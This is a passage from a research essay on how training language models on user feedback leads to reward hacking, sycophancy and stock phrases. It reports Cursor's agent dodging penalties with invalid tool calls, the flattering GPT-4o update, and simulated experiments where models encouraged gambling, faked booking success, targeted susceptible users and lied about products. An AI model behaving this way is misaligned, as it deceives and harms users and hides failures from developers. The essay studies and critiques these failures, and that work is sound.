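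None of these is an entropy penalty, and it isn't clear that one would have helped. If we measure only whether a message contains "bye", the entropy is 0.06 bits when 0.72% of messages contain it and 0.18 bits when 2.8% do. Entropy tripled as "bye" became more common, and it would keep rising until half of all messages contained the word. A term that rewards entropy would therefore favour the change, at least on this measure. It would counter the problem only where the model had already settled on one response, as it seems to have done with gibberish.

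### Later training on live users

Most of the evidence on live feedback comes from companies because they have the users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) notes that few open datasets of real user conversations exist. The later company studies report reward hacking more often than they measure output variety.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has the fastest feedback loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding agent on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The agent calls tools to do things like read files, and the training system originally discarded examples with invalid calls. The agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying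 questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

Meta AI learned to ask fewer questions and Cursor's agent learned to ask more, so feedback doesn't favour any one habit. Which behaviour spreads depends on which one the reward scores too highly. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes hacking less likely to go unnoticed, since real users complain when the product stops working. That is plausible for code, where a user soon notices that nothing has changed, but a needlessly cheerful goodbye is easier to overlook. And in both of Cursor's cases, the developers had to correct the reward themselves.

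Nie and colleagues had a similar experience with their model for AI characters. Their reward models scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. Engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test, and emoji use spiked. They concluded that the model had overfitted to its reward, and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. The main reward came from annotators' preferences, but predictions of user signals may also have contributed, since Nie and colleagues cite this failure as one reason to keep such predictions out of reinforcement learning.

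Nie and colleagues also measured stock phrases, which is the closest any of these live studies comes to measuring variety. The model overused "OMG" (4.14%), "LOL" (3.3%) and "mind blown" (3.2%). Because the model copies habits from its prompts, they wrote a program to remove the phrases or make them less frequent in the SFT examples and the reinforcement learning prompts. Repeated phrases then fell by 60% in live traffic. Such a program can only catch phrases that someone has already noticed, and the drop doesn't show whether the ideas became more varied.

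The most dramatic collapse occurred in simulation. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained Ash, a mental health chatbot, on a combination of 26 predicted behavioral signals, including whether users would return, gain an insight, agree or complain. Before releasing anything, they tested different rewards and training methods on simulated users. Rewarding agreement alone raised predicted retention almost as much as rewarding the full combination, but the simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. They also appeared less distressed, which could be mistaken for an improvement on a dashboard.

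One training method then produced a policy that used "later" for 69.9% of its words. Simulated users complained about this policy at twelve times the usual rate, but the model that predicted retention still ranked it highly. A policy trained by online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead padded its replies to about three times their usual length.

Bad feedback alone can't explain the "later" collapse. The answers in the training pairs hardly ever used the word, and another policy that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same pairs with DPO didn't collapse. The training method turned ordinary preferences into extreme overuse of the word, even though the combined reward penalized complaints. A developer who watched only predicted retention could have released the collapsed policy.

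Zhu and colleagues chose DPO for the version they released and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 users per group. The share of users who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. Users expressed more positive feelings and reported more insights, while complaints hardly changed. They also agreed with the chatbot more often, which could reflect better advice or more flattery. The test shows that training on user signals can improve retention without a visible breakdown, but it didn't measure whether the chatbot's answers became less varied.

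## Flattery, goblins and stock phrases in deployed models

Few companies have compared live models as directly as Meta did with heart reactions. Most evidence about deployed models comes from developers' explanations of what went wrong, news reports, and conversation logs. This evidence covers many more users than most experiments do, but isolating a cause is hard because several things usually changed at once.

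### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything. *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*, by the programmer Willison, describes how the model called someone's proposal to sell excrement on a stick as a gag gift "genius". According to OpenAI, the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

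OpenAI tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines the promising ones into a single update. This update combined changes involving memory, fresher data and user feedback, including the thumbs reward described earlier. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A toy example shows how changes that look harmless separately can add up. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below a plain one, and two changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.12. The plain answer still scores 0.08 higher after one change, but the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher after both. If β is 0.1 and the reference model flatters half the time, the training target is 12% flattery before the changes, 31% with one of them and 60% with both. A developer who tested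 each change separately would see mostly plain answers both times.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and other evidence suggests that the thumbs reward wasn't the only cause. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* quotes chief executive Sam Altman saying the "last couple of" GPT-4o updates had been too sycophantic, so the problem probably started before the April update. OpenAI also saw that memory of past conversations made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

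Some observers blamed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. It included an instruction for GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe". On the Sunday night after the release, OpenAI replaced it with a prompt that instructed the model to avoid flattery, and the next day it began restoring the earlier model. Willison notes that OpenAI later said the "vibe" wording hadn't caused the problem. OpenAI could have measured how much the thumbs reward contributed by training the same update without it, but it doesn't report such a comparison in its account.

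### Why the tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI's offline tests looked good before the launch, and users who tried the update in A/B tests, which give different users different versions, seemed to like it. None of the pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

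*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a later New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), gave a less favourable account. According to The Decoder's summary, a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved the release anyway. This conflicts with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy.

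On either account, user approval influenced the update twice, first as a training reward and then as a reason to release it. A/B tests are poorly suited to catching a model that has learned to please people too much, since such a model will tend to do well on them. The expert testers' doubts were useful because they didn't depend on user approval. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

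OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. However, if users came back more often because they liked being flattered, rewarding retention could make the flattery worse. A longer-term signal is better only if it measures something users would still value on reflection.

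The strict definition of reward hacking requires harm, and there is some evidence of it. The New York Times identified nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. But Altman had begun receiving worrying emails in March, before the update, and the cases don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The cases are more a reason to worry about agreeable models in general than evidence about the thumbs reward.

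Some users also liked GPT-4o's manner. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some objected that the newer GPT-5.2 was colder. A warm tone can therefore satisfy a real preference, although praising a terrible business plan doesn't help someone who is about to invest in it.

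Flattery also varies a lot by subject. In a 2026 analysis of people asking Claude for personal guidance, which Willison quotes, Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A model could look acceptable on average and still often flatter people on the subjects where they are most likely to want agreement. Anthropic's figures don't show whether user feedback was the cause. OpenAI says that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

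The GPT-4o episode therefore supports the first part of the hypothesis, that training on user feedback can push a model towards pleasing people at their expense. It provides little support for the second part, because OpenAI published no measure of variety. The flattery could also be quite specific. The answer about the gag gift, for example, praised its irony, its marketing and the names of its products.

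### How a reward for playfulness produced goblins

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let users choose among several default personalities, since a single one couldn't suit everybody. Training for one of these personalities, "Nerdy", later made OpenAI's models mention goblins often.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, and at the time the words didn't seem common enough to cause alarm.

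The creatures became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked where they appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's system prompt partly explains this, since it included instructions to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness, but the part OpenAI has published doesn't mention goblins.

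OpenAI then compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Because the answers came from the same tasks, the difference can't simply reflect some tasks being better suited to goblins. But the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have mostly favoured the playfulness. If so, "goblin" spread in much the same way as "bye" did in Meta AI.

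The reward applied only to training examples with the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that mentions of the two words without the prompt rose during training by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. Suppose one in 50 Nerdy answers and one in 3,900 other answers mention a goblin. If both rates rise tenfold, they become one in 5 and one in 390. The second rate is still low, but with enough users, many people who never chose the Nerdy personality will see the word.

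### From one model to the next

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of these answers as SFT examples.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

The evidence for the first three steps is fairly direct, since OpenAI could examine both the rewards and the answers. For the fourth, it searched the SFT data of the next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

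The fifth step is harder to confirm. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality, as we would expect if the habit had passed through the SFT data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its training may also have included the faulty reward. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need to train a model on the same SFT examples without that reward.

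If the loop works as OpenAI describes, a KL penalty may not stop it, because the reference model may have learned the habit from the SFT examples. The habit could then build up across releases even if rewards don't compound as described earlier.

The goblin case shows that a small reward can spread a verbal habit through a widely used model, and that the habit can grow from one release to the next. OpenAI designed that reward itself, so the case isn't evidence that user feedback has the same effect. Users' ratings might reinforce a charming phrase in the same way, but here users' complaints helped reveal the problem.

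OpenAI also didn't measure whether answers had become less varied overall. The list of creatures suggests some narrowing of imagery, because a model that calls different bugs gremlins, ogres and pigeons is repeating the same joke.

### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which reduced how often GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures. For future training, it removed the reward that favoured these mentions, which was the original cause of the habit. It also filtered out examples with creature words, which should stop earlier models from passing the habit on.

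These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's employees noticed its habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's coding agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that when OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the result looked more like a goblin. OpenAI added an instruction telling Codex not to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless the user's question clearly called for it. This only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

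These fixes are targeted repairs, like Nie and colleagues' phrase filter, and work only on phrases that someone has noticed. None is an entropy penalty or a requirement for varied answers. OpenAI measured the rise in goblins in November but didn't find the cause until after it had launched GPT-5.4, and by then the examples were in the next model's training data. It doesn't report how often goblins appear in models trained after the repairs. The investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing a model's behaviour, which might help them find the cause of the next such problem sooner.

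### "I will catch you steadily"

In May 2026, WIRED reported that Chinese users were making fun of a phrase ChatGPT kept using, 我会稳稳地接住你, or "I will catch you steadily". Wilkins, in *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*, quotes a freer translation by WIRED's Zeyi Yang, "I'll hold you steadily through whatever comes". Kurir's *Kinezi masovno ismevaju ChatGPT zbog jedne čudne rečenice* says that users shared screenshots of the phrase in technical and mathematical conversations, though it might suit someone in distress. Memes showed ChatGPT as a giant airbag waiting for people to fall. An OpenAI researcher also joked about the phrase in a promotional picture for the company.

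One explanation is that training rewarded the phrase, since annotators may prefer familiar expressions without realising it, and the model then learns to overuse them. Max Spero, who runs the AI-text detection company Pangram, told WIRED that developers don't know how to teach a model that a good phrase stops being good after ten uses. This is the problem described earlier with scoring answers one at a time.

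Another explanation is translation. Language models learn mostly from English text, and LiFO's *Το ChatGPT στην Κίνα υπόσχεται να «σε κρατήσει με ασφάλεια»* compares the phrase with the casual English "I've got you". The Chinese version sounds heavy and sentimental, like something from a therapy session. On this account, the model may use the phrase about as often as an English speaker would say "I've got you", but Chinese readers notice it because it sounds unnatural.

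Both explanations could be right. Training might reward reassurance in English, and the habit might then carry over into Chinese, just as goblins carried over to prompts without the Nerdy personality. But translation can't easily explain another phrase that Wilkins mentions, 砍一刀, roughly "help me cut it once". It comes from advertising for Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping platform, so the model probably picked it up from Chinese text. Annotators might have preferred it because it was familiar, or it might have been common in the pretraining data.

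None of these reports describes a test of either explanation. A developer could count how often the phrase appears in the model's answers before SFT, after SFT and after preference training. If it became common only in the last stage, and the reward model scored answers higher for including it, that would support the feedback explanation. If it was already common before anyone had rated an answer, translation or the training text would be a more likely cause. A developer could also check whether "I've got you" became more frequent in English at the same time.

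The reports don't say how often the phrase appears either. People share screenshots because they are funny, so a meme can make a rare habit look common. Even if feedback did cause the habit, it would have come from paid annotators, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of users' thumbs and hearts.

Users in China have also seen similar phrases from Claude and DeepSeek, according to LiFO. The models may have learned from similar data, or one may have learned from text another wrote. In the second case, a stock phrase could spread to another company's model even if that model's own users and annotators never rewarded it.

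### What ChatGPT's users wrote about

A larger source of evidence is WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) used it to study a broader loop, in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn from the people they have influenced. They suggest that this loop can make people's beliefs less diverse and eventually entrench false ones.

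Their mathematical model shows how this could happen. Suppose a user of the cooking assistant believes that omelettes need milk. The assistant learns this belief from users and repeats it, and the user takes the answer as independent confirmation. The user is now more confident, although nobody has learned anything new about omelettes, and the assistant then learns from that greater confidence. In the model, the group is certain to settle on a false belief if

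number of users × assistant's trust in users × users' trust in assistant > 1

where a trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 users, the threshold is crossed when both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues caution that people may give less weight to each opinion as the group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in. They also simulated 100 people with a small language model, all consulting an authority that summarised the group's own views. On each of four political and social questions, opinions converged near one extreme.

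Neither model includes ratings of answers or a reward to exploit. Beliefs narrow because people mistake their own views, repeated back to them, for new evidence. If the same thing happens with real chatbots, it could reduce diversity without any reward hacking.

### A bend in the trend

For the real data, Qiu and colleagues started with about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree that groups specific concepts into larger and larger clusters. Their main analysis covered the users' messages and only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

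They measured diversity by picking two concepts at random and finding the smallest cluster that contains both:

diversity = 1 − log( average of [size of tree ÷ size of cluster] ) / log( size of tree )

In a tree of 10,000 concepts, the score is 1 if no pair shares a cluster smaller than the whole tree, 0.5 if every pair shares a cluster of 100, and 0 if every pair is identical. The measure is very sensitive to exact repetition. If only 1% of pairs are identical and the rest are completely unrelated, the score falls from 1 to about 0.5. A few people repeatedly pasting the same text could therefore lower it a lot, so it matters that Qiu and colleagues removed about 98,000 conversations that seemed to come from templates.

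Over the year, the moral, political and religious concepts in messages to GPT-4 became less diverse, while those in messages to GPT-3.5 became more diverse. The diversity of all concepts taken together fell for both models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some increases may reflect people discovering new uses for the chatbot.

They then looked at three dates when the website switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of these dates might be due to the new version. On the main measure of diversity, the trend bent downwards all three times. The result for the last version of GPT-3.5 was less robust, since three of the five alternative measures showed no clear effect and a fourth pointed towards more diversity.

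To check whether this only reflected different people using the site, Qiu and colleagues also followed its most active 1% of users and adjusted for factors such as time and language. On all six measures, each person's messages appeared to become less diverse after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

Even a clear result would show only that users were writing about a narrower range of ideas, whereas output collapse is a narrowing of the model's answers. Users of the cooking assistant might ask about omelettes more often because it had stopped suggesting anything else, but they might also do so because the new version explained omelettes better or because people with other interests had moved to a different service. A more direct test would give the old and new versions the same prompts and compare how varied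 their answers were.

The study also can't isolate reward hacking, because a new version of GPT can differ from the last in pretraining data, abilities and refusal rules as well as in training on feedback. WildChat doesn't record how much weight OpenAI gave to user ratings in each version. The study also has only three dates, so an unrelated event could easily coincide with one of them. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity fell. They recommend randomised experiments, which chatbot companies could run on their own users and outside researchers could attempt with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's answers.

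## Experiments with simulated users and with feedback inside one conversation

Having a second language model play the user costs less than experimenting on live users, and it lets the researcher choose what the user rewards and compare the ratings with an outcome not used in training. Other experiments leave the model's parameters fixed and vary only the text of the conversation, which shows how much a model's answers can change without training.

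### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2024, on models that are small by current standards. They built four settings in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
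| Booking help | The user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool always fails | To claim success, change the subject or discourage the booking |
| Advice on an action | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | The user reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The experiments started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In each round, the model answered new conversations, and a simulated user, usually another copy of Llama, rated the answers from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. KTO, a training method, then made the approved answers more probable and the disapproved ones less so. Unlike DPO, KTO doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. The process was repeated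 with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering selling medicine from work to pay for scratch cards. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. Training also made Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, behave much worse.

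### When only a few users reward bad advice

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour by the model, which is implausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the simulated therapy users favour sound advice in their ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement instead, the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sound advice.

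Suppose bad advice raises a susceptible user's rating from 4 to 9 but lowers anyone else's from 8 to 2. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average rating is 7.92 when everyone gets sound advice and 2.14 when everyone gets bad advice. It is highest, at 8.02, when only susceptible users get bad advice, so training favours a model that can identify susceptible users.

At first, the profiles of susceptible users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model could learn to target them from any reliable cue. In one variant, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to exploit the difference even faster. In another, the two groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from what they wrote later. It confused the groups more often, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20%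 of conversations with the others.

Williams and colleagues didn't measure the variety of answers, but targeting works against output collapse by making answers differ more between users. Before training, users with a gambling problem all received roughly the same sensible advice, but after training some received quite different answers.

### Safeguards that failed

Mixing safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem because they rarely contained the cues that triggered the bad advice. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as the original model.

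Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking-help setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

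The filter failed differently in therapy talk and political questions, where it removed most of the blatantly harmful answers, but training on the remaining borderline ones still taught the model to produce blatant ones. A developer who filters out a known harmful behavior may therefore see it return if training keeps rewarding milder versions.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, followed with an experiment that measured harm more directly. They trained Llama models to advise simulated customers choosing among three products. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored the outcome separately from the customer's satisfaction:

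- no purchase scores 0;
- a product that lacks what the customer needs scores −1;
- a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

If a customer needs an 8K television and pays $400 when a suitable one costs $300, the score is 0.75. If the customer buys a television without 8K because the assistant said it had 8K, the score is −1.

When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction while the outcome score fell below zero. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. This result meets the strict definition of reward hacking more clearly than Meta's heart experiment does, because the outcome score fell and was not used in training.

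Liang and colleagues then tested "hindsight feedback", in which customers rated the assistant after a simulation showed them how the purchase turned out. Outcomes now improved during training, and the assistant admitted when no product was suitable. In the cooking example, hindsight feedback means asking for the thumbs-up after the bread is baked. The simulated outcome may be inaccurate, but the assistant gains nothing by overselling a product as long as its sales pitch can't influence the simulation. An online study with real participants also found better outcomes and higher satisfaction.

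Changing who gives the feedback doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) studied training in which an automated judge scored answers against written criteria. It claims only that this training could make the model more agreeable when the criteria described support as validation or deference.

### How far simulated users resemble people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models acting as users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike in style, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. AI agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) attributes part of this problem to assistant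 training, which makes models more positive and subservient than most people.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool never works, and users who follow harmful advice tend to have a good experience. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users would reward bad advice. The experiments are reasonable evidence that the behaviour can arise, but they don't show how often it would.

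Simulations like these are even less informative about output collapse. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and each started from a new situation, so no simulated user could get bored of a phrase by hearing it repeatedly over several days. The method also, in effect, gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one conversation in eight. Real feedback is much sparser and probably more contradictory, which could make outputs narrow more slowly or more erratically.

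### Reward hacking without training

A model can also adapt to feedback within a conversation. In output refinement, the model writes an answer, an evaluator scores it and comments on it, and the model reads the score and comments before rewriting. After several rounds, the answer may reflect the evaluator's mistakes as well as its good advice. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because the feedback is in the model's context (the text it reads) and the weights never change.

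In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this with 23 college application essays. One instance of GPT-3.5 rewrote each essay five times and a second instance acted as the judge, both following a human-written rubric. Human annotators then scored all the versions using the same rubric, without seeing the conversation that produced them.

The judge's scores started close to the human scores but rose well above them as the rewriting went on. By the last rewrite, the humans thought the essays were getting worse. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of scores improved steadily. On ideas, detail and style, human scores levelled off or fell.

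An identical judge that saw each essay in isolation gave scores close to the human ones, so using a language model as a judge doesn't explain the gap. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two instances misread the rubric in the same way when they see the same history. GPT-4 showed the problem less, but newer models still show it. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test results for their code and found that even the latest ones often adapted the code to the faulty feedback.

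Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by a separate team, whose lead author is also named Pan. A model repeatedly rewrote tweets to increase engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic as a side effect. Here, the score may have measured engagement correctly but failed to account for toxicity.

In policy refinement, feedback changes a model's plan or instructions rather than a single answer. The model attempts a task, receives an error or a low score, revises its approach and uses the revision on later tasks. If users complained about long recipes, the cooking assistant might add "keep it short" to its notes and then leave the resting time out of every bread recipe.

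*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a deployed system that revised its own prompt. One revision adopted the vocabulary that an automated judge preferred, which raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not improve its precision at identifying defects. A bad instruction like this can affect every later answer, but a developer can read and delete it.

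### Memory and growing agreement

Chatbots increasingly carry information from one conversation to the next, and OpenAI suspected that this sometimes made GPT-4o more flattering. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effect with 38 students who used a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Forum members had judged each poster to be in the wrong, and an answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint at that.

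Each model answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short profile extracted from that history. The last two columns give the estimated change in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | With conversation history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
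| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. In tests of three memory systems and five models, *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that the memory systems increased sycophancy more than plain chat history did. It traced much of the increase to the step that extracts memories. A summary may keep the user's opinions and drop the discussion that qualified them, although neither result shows this.

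The increase doesn't depend on users rewarding agreement. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 9 points, after reading conversations unrelated to the student. Pushback from the user can also increase sycophancy during a chat. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) describes sycophancy as compounding over several turns and reports that existing remedies worked less well in long exchanges than in single-turn ones.

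When a model increasingly agrees with its users, each person hears a narrower range of views, but answers can become more varied across people. Jain and colleagues also asked models to explain political topics, and students rated the explanations as closer to their own views when the model had correctly inferred those views. A liberal and a conservative would then get different explanations of the same policy, and each would see less that challenged their views.

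### How a phrase reinforces itself

Language models learn to continue patterns, including repeated phrases. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's context raised the probability that the model would write "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. A single repeated token was enough to start the effect. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the effect is stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with.

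Suppose the cooking assistant opens a reply with "Great question!" 10% of the time if it hasn't yet used the phrase in the conversation, 50% of the time after using it once, and 90% of the time after using it twice or more. Averaged over many conversations, the phrase opens 10% of first replies, 26% of fourth replies and 55% of tenth replies. This increase happens even though the model's parameters stay the same and nobody rewards any of the replies.

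Speech models show a similar pattern. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that can listen and talk at the same time, which sometimes get stuck repeating words such as "yeah". The repeated word had usually become more frequent before the loop began. When the experimenters inserted "purple", a word that hadn't come up, the models said it more often over the next 20 seconds, and more insertions led to more repetition.

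Text models copy content as well as wording from their earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, examined GPT-5.2's replies in 150 real conversations. An automated classifier judged that 14.3% of the replies wrongly carried something over from an earlier one, such as an invented fact or a piece of code. Most often, the model kept following its earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This makes the length of the earlier replies alone an unlikely cause, but the result is unsurprising, since a model can hardly carry over an invented fact it no longer sees.

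This loop can look like reward hacking. If a user thanks the assistant and it keeps using the same cheerful opening, by the tenth reply it seems to have learned that cheerfulness leads to thanks. To distinguish self-copying from a response to approval, a test could keep the user's thanks but replace the assistant's earlier openings with neutral ones. If the habit disappears, the model was copying itself. If it persists, and also weakens when the thanks are removed, the model was responding to approval.

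Training and copying can also reinforce each other. If a reward makes a phrase slightly more common in first replies, the model has more chances to start copying it in later ones. Those conversations may then become prompts for the next round of training, as happened with emojis in Nie and colleagues' model.

### What a training penalty can reach

An entropy penalty is applied during training, so it affects later conversations only through the changed weights. If the training prompts are single questions, training never applies the penalty to a tenth reply. In the "Great question!" example, if training halved the chance of a first use to 5% but left the copying unchanged, the phrase would still open 34% of tenth replies. If training removed the copying instead, the phrase would open 10% of replies throughout the conversation.

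Training on long conversations could directly discourage a model from copying its earlier replies. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) did this for AI agents, which tend to treat their own past replies as examples to imitate. Since agents copy more when the history is longer, the method generates replies to the same situation with long and short histories, then uses preference training, rather than an entropy penalty, to favor the replies that copy less. This reduced copying and improved performance in eight test environments.

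A developer can also change what the model reads. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced better answers than keeping the full text, and made the answers about a quarter shorter. Penalizing repeated words as the model writes also acts directly on the conversation. But some history is necessary for variety. If the cooking assistant's input doesn't include yesterday's omelette suggestion, it has no way to avoid suggesting an omelette again.

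## Where models lose variety during post-training

The main alternative to feedback as an explanation is that models lose variety earlier, when they learn to imitate the example answers in SFT. Some developers of open models publish a checkpoint, or copy of the model, from each training stage. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts and see at which stage the variety disappears.

### A collapse blamed on the wrong method

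A 2022 post from Conjecture reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time it was asked "Are bugs real?", saying that there is no one answer. When asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas an older base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, didn't help. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

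The post's original title blamed RLHF. Its author then learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't trained this model with RLHF, and added a correction. Other researchers later tried the random-number prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the model didn't collapse onto 97. They saw no strong reason for RLHF to cause more collapse than fine-tuning, since RLHF usually includes a KL penalty and fine-tuning usually doesn't.

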